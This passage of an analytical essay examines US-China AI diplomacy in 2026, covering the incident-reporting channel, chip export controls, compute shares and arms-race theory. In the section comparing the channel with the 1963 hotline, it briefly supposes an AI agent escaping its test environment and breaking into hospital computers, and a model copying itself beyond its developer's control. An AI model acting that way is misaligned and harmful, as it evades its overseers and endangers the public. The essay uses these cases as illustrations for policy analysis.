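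Washington then publicly urged a faster move to the post-quantum standards, which anyone can adopt, including China. This fits the standoff narrative poorly, because a government intent on a strategic monopoly would have kept quiet and read its rivals' messages for as long as it could. Both companies plan to finish their own move in the first half of 2027. The advantage will shrink as others follow, although messages intercepted earlier could remain readable if they relied on the affected algorithms. Secrecy about the methods fits the narrative, but ordinary caution about an unrepaired flaw would explain it equally well.

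The companies have not revealed whether they found the same weaknesses or exactly when each made its discoveries. The timing matters more for MAIM. A lead of a few days would have been too short to do much with, but a six-month lead would have given the first company time to exploit a discovery that nobody else knew about.

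## The US-China talks on superintelligence in 2026

In September 2026, the US and China agreed to open a channel for AI incidents and to hold talks that Washington calls the Super Intelligence Dialogue. Despite the name, the talks cover AI in general. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times between May and November and agreed on a forum, a channel and some statements of principle, but defined very little. If the December cryptography findings alarmed officials in Beijing, they had a new way to raise the matter, at least in principle.

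### The nuclear precedent and the Beijing summit

The precedent dates from November 2024, when Joe Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments reported this in their published accounts of the meeting. Their officials had held a first round of talks on AI in Geneva that May.

The Lima statement included no inspections, and an outsider could hardly check whether a rival's nuclear command system contains AI. But inspections probably weren't needed, because neither leader gains by letting a machine start a nuclear war, and the statement covers a single decision that only a handful of people can make. Each side would presumably keep such a promise anyway, so its main use is to reassure the other.

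Trump's visit to Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026 was the first by an American president in nine years. Its main outcome was the phrase "a constructive relationship of strategic stability", which is what the two countries should build, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) of 17 May. In nuclear theory, strategic stability means that neither side has a reason to strike first. Here the term covers the whole relationship, including tariffs and farm exports, so it is poor evidence that either leader sees AI as a nuclear-style standoff.

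Opinions differed on what the visit achieved on AI. Specialists in Stanford University's DigiChina *Forum* saw uncertain promise in the newly announced consultation channels. Fudan University (2026) was more hopeful, thinking the meeting had moved AI into a more pragmatic framework for strategic dialogue. CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* (2026) describes Beijing as trying to gain time by extending the trade truce and preventing new tariffs and export controls. If that is right, China's willingness to discuss AI later in the year doesn't show how much it fears AI, since good relations also served its trade policy.

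### What the two governments agreed in Washington

The AI talks began in New York, where economic officials from both countries met a few days before Xi's state visit of 23 to 25 September. They discussed sharing information about AI risks and warning each other early of threats (Hürriyet Daily News, *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the push for a channel for reporting AI incidents. The American side wanted an alert system for incidents serious enough to threaten national security (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*).

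On the morning of the summit, Trump said that he expected no guardrails and wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is" (Political Wire, *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails*, 2026). He added that China's position was the same. Xi's remarks at the White House don't fully support this. In the version that Sputnik's Chinese edition (2026) published, Xi said that the two AI powers should each develop their strengths rather than guard against each other, and should jointly prevent the misuse of AI.

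The White House released its account late on 25 September, and China followed the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two texts together, and they are nearly identical, except that the American text uses "SI" wherever the Chinese text uses "AI". Both governments agreed to hold a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and to establish a bilateral channel for incidents. The White House also announced that the leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", but the Chinese list, Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), does not include this agreement or use the term.

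The disagreement over the name could matter in an emergency. Officials who receive an alert about a "super intelligence incident" would need to know whether it concerns a faulty customer-service program or a system that is improving itself beyond its developers' control.

AI is the seventh of the eight items on the Chinese list, after drug enforcement and before the arrival of two giant pandas in Atlanta. The two militaries' plan to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible appears in a separate paragraph. Beijing therefore grouped the AI channel with the visit's civilian business rather than with military crisis communication.

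Neither government has defined an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, adds that it isn't clear what each side would have to tell the other. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent, in a New York speech on 10 November, said he wanted the talks to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" and expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had announced who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

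The Trump administration was much clearer about what it would not accept. In September Trump was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House science and technology office, wrote that the dialogue must not "drift toward global governance" and rejected any "globalist scheme of control". Washington has also asked the G20 group of large economies not to govern AI. These refusals are consistent with the channel, because two countries can warn each other of accidents without global rules, but they rule out an international inspectorate or a shared limit on how capable models may become.

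### Shenzhen and the "minimum guardrails"

By the time the leaders met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump had softened a little. In an NBC interview reported in BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), he said that he and Xi both thought it good to have at least minimum guardrails, but that they had not discussed what the minimum was. The same day, he repeated that he would not allow strong regulation of superintelligence.

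China's published account of the meeting, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), describes no guardrails. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI's safety risks and to ensure that AI "always remains under human control". Trump could share this aim without accepting any particular safeguard. The reports of agreed guardrails are therefore unsupported, if an agreement has to require a government to do or stop doing something.

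Bessent went further on 20 November, telling CNBC that the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He also put it more narrowly, saying that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions" and that no major operation should be launched without a human involved.

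These versions would permit different things. If a commander launches a swarm of drones that then chooses its own targets, the swarm complies with the narrow version because a human launched the operation. It violates the broad version unless an order given hours earlier counts as involvement in each later decision. Militaries would also have to agree on which actions are major. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported on 28 November that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

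China's account of Shenzhen doesn't mention a military understanding either. Xi may have agreed to one in private, and it would fit his public remarks about human control. But China could easily disown a commitment that only Washington has announced, whereas both governments published the Lima statement.

Bessent's version would also be harder to keep than the Lima statement, even if both governments meant it. Waiting for a human to approve a nuclear launch is a small disadvantage compared with an accidental war, but in a drone battle or a missile defence, the side that waits may lose. Each military would therefore want to verify that the other was waiting too, but neither government has proposed a way to do so.

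| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | US-China Super Intelligence Dialogue | China-US AI Dialogue |
| Next exchange after September | By November | In November |
| Incident channel | Agreed, with no definition of an incident | The same |
| The term "super intelligence" | Both leaders adopted it | Absent |
| Guardrails | Trump: good to have a minimum, undefined | Absent |
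| Human control | Bessent: humans involved in major military actions | Xi: AI should always remain under human control |

China's commerce ministry said on 24 September that the two sides had held their first AI dialogue during the New York trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). It was the first under the trade mechanism, since the Geneva talks came earlier. This explains why both governments called the November meeting the "next" exchange. It is less clear whether that exchange took place. Bessent had said that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, and the presidents did discuss AI there, but neither Xinhua's account nor AsiaOne's report of the CNBC interview mentions a separate session of experts. The presidents' conversation could itself count as the "next" exchange under the September wording, even if nobody compared testing methods.

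Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December, when tariffs will take up some of their attention. So will chips, because the Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on Chinese access to them three days before the Shenzhen meeting. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes hand-holding and a brief hug, with the dispute over AI chips unresolved.

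### How the channel compares with the 1963 hotline

Berkowitz notes that some people liken the AI channel to the "red telephone" of the Cold War. The actual hotline was a teleprinter link between Washington and Moscow. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the American government needed nearly twelve hours to receive and decode one long message from Nikita Khrushchev. The two governments agreed to set up the link the following June. Written messages gave each side time to translate and think, and reduced the risk of mishearing.

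The hotline let each government explain actions that the other could see and might misread. In June 1967, during the Six-Day War, Israeli forces attacked the American ship *Liberty*, and the US Navy sent aircraft towards it. The Soviet Union could have thought that the United States was entering the war, so Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to tell the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that the aircraft were going only to investigate.

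An AI channel could do something similar. If an AI agent in a Chinese laboratory got out of its test environment and broke into the computers of American hospitals, Beijing could quickly explain that this was an accident and tell the Americans how to shut the agent out.

The 1963 agreement didn't define an emergency either, so the AI channel's vagueness doesn't discredit it. The superpowers were more specific in 1971, when they promised to notify each other immediately of any accident or unauthorised act that might detonate a nuclear weapon. They also promised to report unidentified objects on their missile warning systems if these could create a risk of war, and to announce some missile tests in advance. A comparable AI agreement might require an alert when a model copies itself outside its developer's control, when someone steals a model with dangerous capabilities, or when a military system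 fires without authorisation. The two governments could write such a list without settling who is ahead in AI.

Even with a list, limits on AI would be harder to check than limits on nuclear weapons. Governments could use satellites to count missile silos and submarines, but nobody can count copies of a model that way. The same data centre can also train either a medical model or one that writes cyberweapons.

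It is also harder to tell who is responsible for an AI incident than for a missile fired from land, which leaves a track back to its launch site. An AI-run cyberattack may use a stolen model on rented servers in a third country. In his CNBC interview, Bessent complained of "dangerous" Chinese models being used in cyberattacks, but Chinese developers publish so many open-weight models that the person using one could be anywhere, including the United States.

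Claims about AI accidents are also hard to verify. If Moscow had called a missile launch an accident, Washington could have compared the claim with its own radar data. A government told that the other country's AI model had escaped and been shut down would have much less evidence. It would want to see the developer's internal records, which contain commercial and perhaps military secrets.

Private ownership makes it harder for the two governments to tell each other about AI incidents. The American and Soviet governments owned their nuclear weapons and could expect to hear quickly if something went wrong. With AI, a company has to notice the incident and tell its own government before that government can tell the other. Neither September text places any duty on companies.

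### What a message or a silence would tell the other side

A rough calculation with invented figures shows how the channel works and why verification and company reporting matter so much. Suppose American officials see serious damage from a Chinese AI system and put the chance of a deliberate attack at 30 percent. Suppose also that Beijing would report a real accident 80 percent of the time and would falsely report an accident after 40 percent of attacks.

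| Chance of a report after an accident | Chance of a false report after an attack | Chance of an attack, given a report | Chance of an attack, given silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 40% | 18% | 56% |
| 80% | 10% | 5% | 66% |
| 80% | 80% | 30% | 30% |
| 40% | 40% | 30% | 30% |

In the first row, a report lowers the estimated chance of an attack from 30 to 18 percent. Verification would make lying riskier, and if an attacker then sent a false report only 10 percent of the time, a report would lower the estimate to 5 percent. If an attacker would send a report as readily as an innocent government, the Americans learn nothing from it. They also learn nothing in the last row, because Beijing often fails to report real accidents. Companies may not have told it about them.

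The channel can also make things worse. Without one, the Americans can infer nothing from silence, but with a channel that usually works, silence raises the estimate to 56 percent or more. That is dangerous if the Chinese government is silent only because it doesn't yet know what happened. Requiring companies to report quickly would reduce this danger, as would an understanding that an early message may contain only "we have seen this and are investigating".

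A call about an AI incident could realistically go unanswered. The United States and China have had a direct link between their leaders since 1998 and one between their defence ministries since 2008, but after American aircraft shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Chinese defence minister declined the Pentagon's request for a call. A line for AI incidents will need officials who are allowed to answer it when relations are bad.

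### Whether AI risk is more like a missile or a pathogen

Some people think AI risk resembles a pathogen more than a missile, which would change the channel's purpose. Unlike a missile, which has an owner and a target, a pathogen can escape from a careless laboratory, spread across borders and harm the country it came from. On this view, an AI system that escapes human control threatens both countries no matter which one built it, and an open-weight model with a dangerous ability resembles a released virus because nobody can recall the copies. Each government would then want its rival to have good safety practices, much as it wants foreign laboratories to contain their viruses.

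Disease control also offers a model for deciding when to call. Under the International Health Regulations, a government asks whether an outbreak's effects are serious, whether it is unusual, whether it could spread abroad, and whether it could lead to restrictions on travel or trade. If at least two of the four answers are yes, it must notify the World Health Organization within 24 hours. An AI version could use similar questions, and no one would have to count weapons or prove who was to blame.

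But public health also shows how such duties fail. China concealed the extent of the SARS outbreak for months in 2002 and 2003, and governments still have reasons to delay, since a report can reduce trade and tourism. Governments could have similar reasons not to report an AI accident. Beijing might fear that an honest report would be used to argue for more American export controls, and Washington might not want to reveal the weaknesses of its best models.

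Comparing AI to a pathogen works best for accidents and for misuse by criminals or terrorists, and works badly for a capability that its owner wants to keep. A government gains little from an uncontrolled outbreak, but the December cryptography findings could help whoever understands them read other people's messages. Officials who see AI as a pathogen would want to share such a finding quickly, while those who see it as a missile would want to keep it to themselves. A dialogue that covers all of AI will have to deal with both views.

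### How the talks fit the four narratives

The diffusion game explains the tone of the talks better than their limits. If both countries gain from using AI widely, they should be willing to exchange testing methods, because hospitals and factories are more likely to adopt systems they trust. Xi's remark about developing strengths rather than guarding against each other fits this narrative well. But a country short of advanced chips would also say this if it wanted fewer export controls, so the remark doesn't prove that China believes it.

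The innovation race narrative explains Trump's refusals. Bessent calls the lead of American laboratories the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. A government whose priority is staying ahead would reject rules that might slow its companies down but accept a warning system, which would burden them little, and this is close to what happened in September.

The new chip restrictions, which came in the same week as the friendly meeting in Shenzhen, support the arms race narrative. The military understanding is not strong evidence against it, because countries in an arms race often agree on limits that suit both, and so far neither government has identified any weapon that would have to change under this one.

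The nuclear standoff narrative predicted crisis channels, and the two governments have agreed to create one. But its purpose differs from what MAIM would require, which is a channel for governments to state which research projects they could not tolerate and what they would do about them. Bessent has described warnings about accidents and a wish to avoid misunderstandings, and neither government has published anything about limits on a rival's research. The talks also began within a trade negotiation, an unlikely setting for discussing sabotage.

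Supporters of MAIM can reasonably reply that the 1963 hotline didn't limit any weapons, yet nine years later the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missile defences. A channel for accidents would also be useful in the world that Hendrycks and colleagues describe, where a failed training run could be either a bug or covert sabotage, and each government would need to hear the other's explanation. The channel therefore fits their forecast, but governments that feared only accidents would have created it too. If either side used it to demand that the other stop a project, that would be evidence for a standoff.

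## American controls on AI chips, 2022 to 2026

The chip restrictions that took effect on the day of the Shenzhen meeting belong to a policy that began in October 2022. The policy follows the arms race narrative's reasoning that advanced AI needs enormous numbers of chips and American companies design the best ones, so the United States can slow China down by refusing to sell them. Washington followed that reasoning fairly consistently until 2025. Since then it has loosened some controls and tightened others. In 2026 it approved sales of a powerful chip to ten Chinese companies, but Beijing kept most of those chips out.

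### How the controls work

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, runs the controls. It defines most restricted chips by their total processing performance (TPP), which is how many trillion operations a chip can do per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H200 does about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its score is 990 × 16, or about 15,800. It works twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, which gives the same score, so a seller can't make the chip look weaker by quoting its speed in another format.

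Any threshold gives companies a reason to design chips that fall just below it. The October 2022 rule restricted chips that were both fast and quick to exchange data with one another, and Nvidia responded by selling versions with slower connections in China. BIS dropped the connection-speed test a year later, in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). Nvidia then designed the H20, which has about 15 percent of the H200's processing power but plenty of memory. That makes it better at running a finished model than at training a new one.

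Factories in Taiwan make these chips, but American law covers them because Washington claims authority over foreign goods made with American technology. The 2022 rule also restricted the machines China would need to make advanced chips itself. BIS's December 2024 rule, *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), extended the equipment controls and added high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to an AI processor. A day after the announcement, Beijing banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, materials with uses in electronics and weapons. The timing makes this some of the best evidence for the arms race narrative, since both governments were withholding inputs and Beijing was plainly reacting to Washington.

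A restricted chip can still go to China if BIS grants a licence. BIS refuses applications by default under a "presumption of denial", but has no default answer under case-by-case review. Washington can therefore allow or block sales without changing the list of restricted chips.

### Ways around the controls

The simplest way around an export control is to buy the chips before it takes effect. The hedge fund behind DeepSeek had about 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips before the controls began in October 2022.

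Others smuggle the chips. On 8 December 2025, federal prosecutors in Texas announced that they had broken up a network that exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million of H100 and H200 chips. On the same day, Donald Trump announced that he would allow H200 sales to approved Chinese customers.

A far larger case, still only alleged, involves Megaspeed, a company in Singapore. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that American officials suspect it of passing on Nvidia chips. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) puts Megaspeed's deals with Nvidia at $12 billion and reports that some of the chips may have gone to China. A headline in The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* gives a different figure, more than $7 billion of alleged sales to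 China.

A Chinese company can also buy chips through a subsidiary in another country. Such subsidiaries have needed a licence too since November 2023, but the rules became unclear in 2025. In its last days, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which would have sorted the world into tiers for chip licences and controlled the parameters of some advanced closed models. In May 2025 the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* reports that this created an opening for Chinese companies abroad that lasted about a year.

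On 31 May 2026, BIS issued guidance that the 2023 requirement still applied. CM Trade Law's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) states that the requirement had been in full force all along. Trump officials also dispute that a gap ever existed, according to Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026). Nobody seems to know how many chips Chinese subsidiaries bought during the year of the disputed gap, and the guidance let data centres keep using the chips they already had.

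The last route is to rent chips abroad. A developer in Beijing can train a model on chips in Malaysia without any chip crossing the Chinese border. Until November 2026 the controls mostly applied to the chips and their owners, so a customer who only used the chips remotely was hard to regulate.

### The H20 and H200 decisions

In April 2025 the Trump administration began requiring a licence to export Nvidia's H20 chip to China, which stopped sales. It reversed course in July and promised to grant the licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the US government 15 percent of its revenue from H20 sales in China. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said Chinese developers should get enough American chips to become "addicted" to American technology. Meanwhile, Chinese officials summoned Nvidia to explain possible security flaws in the H20 and discouraged companies from buying it.

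The H200, a much better chip, followed the same course. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved it from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. The change covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory speed under a set limit, which includes the H200 but not Nvidia's newer designs. The exporter must certify that the sale won't delay any American customer's order. Total shipments of a product to China and Macau can't exceed half of what American customers have received. An independent American laboratory must also test samples from each shipment in the United States. The chips therefore go from Taiwan to the United States first, where the government collects a 25 percent tariff on them, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

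In July a senior commerce official, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that "very few" of Nvidia's H200 chips had reached China or Hong Kong (Quaggin (2026), in *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). Beijing approved the first deliveries in August. According to James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, the United States allowed each buyer up to 100,000 chips, but most of them had to stay outside the mainland. By early November several large internet companies had obtained about 10,000 each.

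On 17 November, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said that the company had sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter ending 25 October and was no longer shipping them, but didn't explain why it had stopped. The sales were about 2 percent of the $107.6 billion that Nvidia earned from data centres that quarter, and a fifth of the alleged value of Megaspeed's deals.

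AsiaOne also relays a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200 chips were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large imports. This is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's figure of $2.4 billion. At roughly $30,000 a chip, that would buy 80,000 chips, while 600,000 would cost $18 billion. Nvidia may not have counted all of them as sales yet, or the reported number may be too high. A total of 80,000 fits better with ten approved companies holding about 10,000 chips each.

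### The November 2026 rule on rented computing

The newest rule covers renting remote access to advanced chips. Press accounts of it conflict, so the details here follow the official text, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). BIS made the rule public on 16 November, and it took effect on 19 November, when the Federal Register published it.

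A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the data centre will provide a significant amount of computing to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The rule also covers companies headquartered elsewhere if their ultimate parent is in one of those countries. BIS will review applications case by case. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the American law firm Morrison Foerster, gives the threshold as a combined TPP of 12 million, which is about 760 H200 chips. Data centres that work together as one system count as one. If a data centre takes on such customers after it has received its chips, its owner or operator needs a licence.

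Data centres, foreign chip foundries and chip exporters have to find out who their customers are. They must check for direct and indirect ownership from China, Macau and the embargoed countries.

The rule also requires a licence for any shipment of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS considers diversion likely. Companies with an American headquarters or parent are exempt if BIS receives the required reports. A Malaysian cloud company therefore needs a licence for chips that Microsoft could install in Malaysia without one.

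The official text of the new restrictions covers data centres wherever they are. It allows 90 days, ending on 17 February 2027, for data centres that were already providing significant computing to the listed companies, and a separate 30 days for goods already in transit. Johnson describes the restrictions as applying to data centres in embargoed countries, and reports that the 90 days are for companies with pending or ongoing chip sales to get licences.

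The data centre requirement doesn't apply to commercial recommender systems, which choose what online shops and social media show their users. ByteDance could rent chips in Singapore to pick videos, but would need a licence to train a chatbot with the same chips. This exemption could be awkward to enforce, because the data centre's operator would have to know what its customer was running.

BIS gives a largely military rationale for the controls. It says Chinese access to computing could support better weapons, cyber-espionage and disinformation, among other things. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, used the language of a race in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). "Our most advanced AI chips are simply not for sale to our foremost enemy," he said. This was technically correct, since the H200 is no longer among Nvidia's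 most advanced chips.

*BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the agency's announcement, attributes the rule to the Treasury and the National Security Council rather than to BIS. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was also leading the AI talks with China. Either the administration saw no conflict between restricting China's compute and asking for its cooperation on accidents, or it wanted something to bargain with in Shenzhen.

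### How much compute each country has

Epoch AI, an American research group, uses customs records to estimate where AI chips go, which is possible because almost all advanced chips pass through packaging plants in Taiwan. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news article, reports Epoch AI's October 2026 estimates. The United States has acquired 72 percent of the world's AI compute since 2022, and its share rose to 78 percent in the first half of 2026. China has about 10 percent of the compute but 18 percent of the chips, so the average AI chip in China is about half as powerful as the average chip elsewhere.

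The gap between individual sites is even larger. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier, 2026) estimates that Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia has 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee, which is the largest in the world.

Chinese figures are more favourable to China. Wu Hequan of the Chinese Academy of Engineering puts China's share of global computing capacity at 21 percent and the United States' at 46 percent, and expects China's to reach 30 percent by 2030 (Li (2026), in *China’s share of global computing capacity likely to reach 30% by 2030*). He is probably counting ordinary servers as well as AI chips. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, which counts only AI compute and measures it by electrical power, puts China at 11 percent now and 15 percent in 2031. It takes the current figure from Epoch, so it isn't an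 independent check.

Epoch's estimate may understate what Chinese companies can use. Epoch presumably counts a chip in Malaysia towards Malaysia's total even if ByteDance rents it, and smugglers don't declare their chips accurately to customs.

Domestic production hasn't made up the difference. Wing's *China's Open-Weight Takeover*, a venture investor's overview, estimates that China can make 250,000 to 300,000 chips of the class of Huawei's 910C in 2026. At that rate, the 600,000 chips reportedly waiting in Hong Kong would equal at least two years of Chinese production. The manufacturer SMIC could supply more processors, but China can't make enough high-bandwidth memory for them. If so, the December 2024 restriction on memory matters more today than the better-known restrictions on finished chips.

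### Chips, algorithms and what the shortage prevents

Chinese developers say access to chips is one of their main constraints. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, told an interviewer in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. In January 2026 Lin Junyang, then technical head of Alibaba's Qwen models, complained that serving customers used up most of his team's compute, while American rivals could devote huge amounts to research. Both men had reasons to emphasize a shortage, since it excuses a lag and makes any success more impressive, but their complaints are consistent with the figures for compute.

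A chip shortage also slows the search for more efficient algorithms, because researchers find them largely by running experiments, which need chips. This counts against the common argument that DeepSeek's efficient models show chips matter less than supporters of the controls assume.

A rough calculation shows where a shortage would hurt. California's AI safety law, SB 53, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, so that is a reasonable size to assume for a frontier training run. Suppose each H200 runs at 40 percent of its top speed on 16-bit numbers. A training run of 10²⁶ operations would then take:

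| H200 chips | What the number corresponds to | Time for one run |
|---|---|---|
| 760 | Threshold in the November 2026 rule | More than 10 years |
| 10,000 | What several Chinese companies had each obtained by November | Nearly 10 months |
| 100,000 | One company's full American allowance | About a month |

A company with its full allowance could train such a model in a month. A company with only 10,000 chips would have an outdated model by the time it finished training. Large Chinese companies have other chips too, so a single training run is probably within their reach. They would have more trouble running hundreds of experiments beforehand and serving millions of customers during the final run, which is roughly what Lin described.

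The controls can slow algorithmic research in China, but they can't stop Chinese developers from using algorithms discovered elsewhere. An idea leaked from an American laboratory is as useful on Huawei chips as on smuggled American ones, as long as the developer has enough chips.

The November threshold looks very low beside these figures. No one could train a frontier model on 760 chips in a useful time. A limit that low also affects experiments and serving customers, and BIS wants to restrict the running of advanced models as well as their training. But a company could still rent 700 chips in each of many unconnected data centres, which would work for answering users' questions, though not for one big training run.

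### Whether the controls preserve the American lead

The United States has a sevenfold advantage over China in compute, and the advantage is still growing. Supporters of the controls can cite this lead, but the United States might have had it without the controls. By Graylin's figures, the United States spends at least twelve times as much on AI as China does, which would more than account for the gap.

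Chinese companies can't spend money on chips that nobody will sell them, so the shortage probably holds down Chinese investment, though not by enough to explain most of the American advantage. The H200 allowances give a rough idea of how much the companies might have bought. If all ten had allowances of 100,000 chips, the chips would cost about $30 billion in total, more than a third of Graylin's highest figure for China's yearly spending.

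The opposing case is that the controls speed up Chinese self-reliance. Before 2022, Chinese internet companies had little reason to buy from Huawei because Nvidia's chips were better and came with familiar software. The controls gave Huawei customers who had no other supplier, and their purchases fund its next generation of chips. James reports that domestic chips are taking over the Chinese market. A cluster of 100,000 Chinese AI processors began operating in Zhengzhou in the summer of 2026 and could meet 5 to 10 percent of the country's demand for running models, according to Li (2026), a *GT Economic Investigates* report in the state newspaper Global Times.

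However, Beijing wanted its own chips long before the controls, and set up its first national chip fund in 2014. When Washington offered the H200 in 2026, Beijing restricted imports to reduce dependence on American technology, even though Chinese companies were short of computing power. This is a problem for Lutnick's plan to keep Chinese developers addicted, which depends on Beijing allowing the imports. It also weakens the claim that ending the controls would end the drive for self-reliance. Perhaps it would have in 2021, but by 2026 Washington had banned the H20 and allowed it again within a few months, which gave Beijing good reason not to depend on American chips.

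The controls on chipmaking equipment and memory are easier to defend than those on finished chips, because refusing to sell chips raises demand for Huawei's products, while refusing to sell equipment and memory limits how many Huawei can make. A government could sensibly sell older chips and withhold the means of making new ones, which is close to American policy since January 2026. The main risk is that Chinese companies learn to make the equipment and memory themselves. That would take years, so the controls could work well until about 2030 and still leave the United States worse off afterwards. Whether that tradeoff is worthwhile depends on whether the years before 2030 matter more than the years after, which is part of the argument over whether the race has a finish line.

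### Selling a key input to a rival

The policy of 2022 to 2024 fits the arms race narrative well. Washington withheld chips from China at a high cost to American companies, and Beijing retaliated. The policy since 2025 doesn't fit a pure arms race, because Washington has licensed sales of a key input to its rival and taken a share of the proceeds.

A weaker version of the narrative still fits the controls. In the January rule, BIS explained that the conditions are meant to keep China's computing capabilities from exceeding America's. This policy allows some sales because it aims to keep America ahead, not to deny China chips altogether. Governments sometimes sell older equipment and keep the best for themselves, but the buyers are normally friendly countries.

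Washington has also bargained over the controls. In September 2025, BIS extended its restrictions to companies at least half owned by firms on its blacklists. Two months later it suspended the extension for a year, in *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2025), as part of a truce in which Beijing suspended new limits on rare earth exports. Rivals in an arms race also make deals, but usually to limit weapons. This deal concerned trade, and a government convinced that chips would decide its military future would be reluctant to negotiate over them alongside soybeans.

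None of the rules has an end date or lapses when AI reaches some level of capability. Regulators seldom plan the end of their own rules, so the omission counts only slightly against Dario Amodei's reason for the controls, which is that they matter most during a critical period of several years.

The strongest evidence about the nuclear standoff narrative is that Beijing turned away chips that were legal, available and better than China's own. A government that expected superintelligence within a few years, and thought that coming second meant defeat, would take every chip it could get. Beijing may have feared hidden tracking or a remote off switch, a reasonable worry when *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends chips that report which country they are in. But a government in a desperate race would probably accept that risk, at least for civilian research. Beijing chose to protect its chip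 industry instead, which makes sense only if it expects the competition to last long enough for that industry to catch up.

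## Military AI in the United States and China

Scholars who reject "arms race" as a name for the whole AI competition usually accept that the two armed forces could be in one. Whether they are in one depends on how fast each side's spending is growing and why. The American figures are public but combine AI with drones and logistics, and China publishes no figure for military AI. The available evidence shows that the United States has proposed a drone build-up large enough to qualify as an arms race build-up, but it doesn't show that China is matching it.

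### What counts as an arms race

Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, uses a strict test for an arms race in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), taken from a 1979 article by Michael Wallace. The countries must be rivals of roughly comparable strength, with defence policies that depend heavily on each other. Military spending must grow abnormally fast in both at the same time, and the rivalry must cause the growth. Wallace put normal growth at 4 to 5 percent a year after inflation, and growth in an arms race at more than 10 percent, sometimes as much as 25 percent.

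The naval race between Britain and Germany before 1914 is the standard example of an arms race. Each government responded to particular decisions by the other. Germany began building a large battle fleet in 1898. In 1906 Britain launched HMS *Dreadnought*, which made every older battleship obsolete, including Britain's own. That gave Germany a chance to catch up, and in 1908 it raised its building rate from three large ships a year to four. British ministers feared that Germany was secretly building even faster. They debated ordering four ships or six, and in 1909 they settled on eight. Britain's naval budget rose from about £32 million to about £40 million in two years, or 12 percent a year.

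Even this case is not a pure example. German industrialists and politicians also wanted the fleet for domestic reasons, and Britain was partly reacting to an overestimate, because by 1912 Germany had far fewer of the new battleships than the Admiralty had predicted.

That mistake would be easier to make with AI. James Lewis, of the think tank CEPA, points out that counting battleships or missiles used to show who was ahead, whereas people can select AI statistics to support almost any story. He would stop applying the term to AI, because AI is a software tool that companies develop mainly for profit.

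### Scharre's argument about spending

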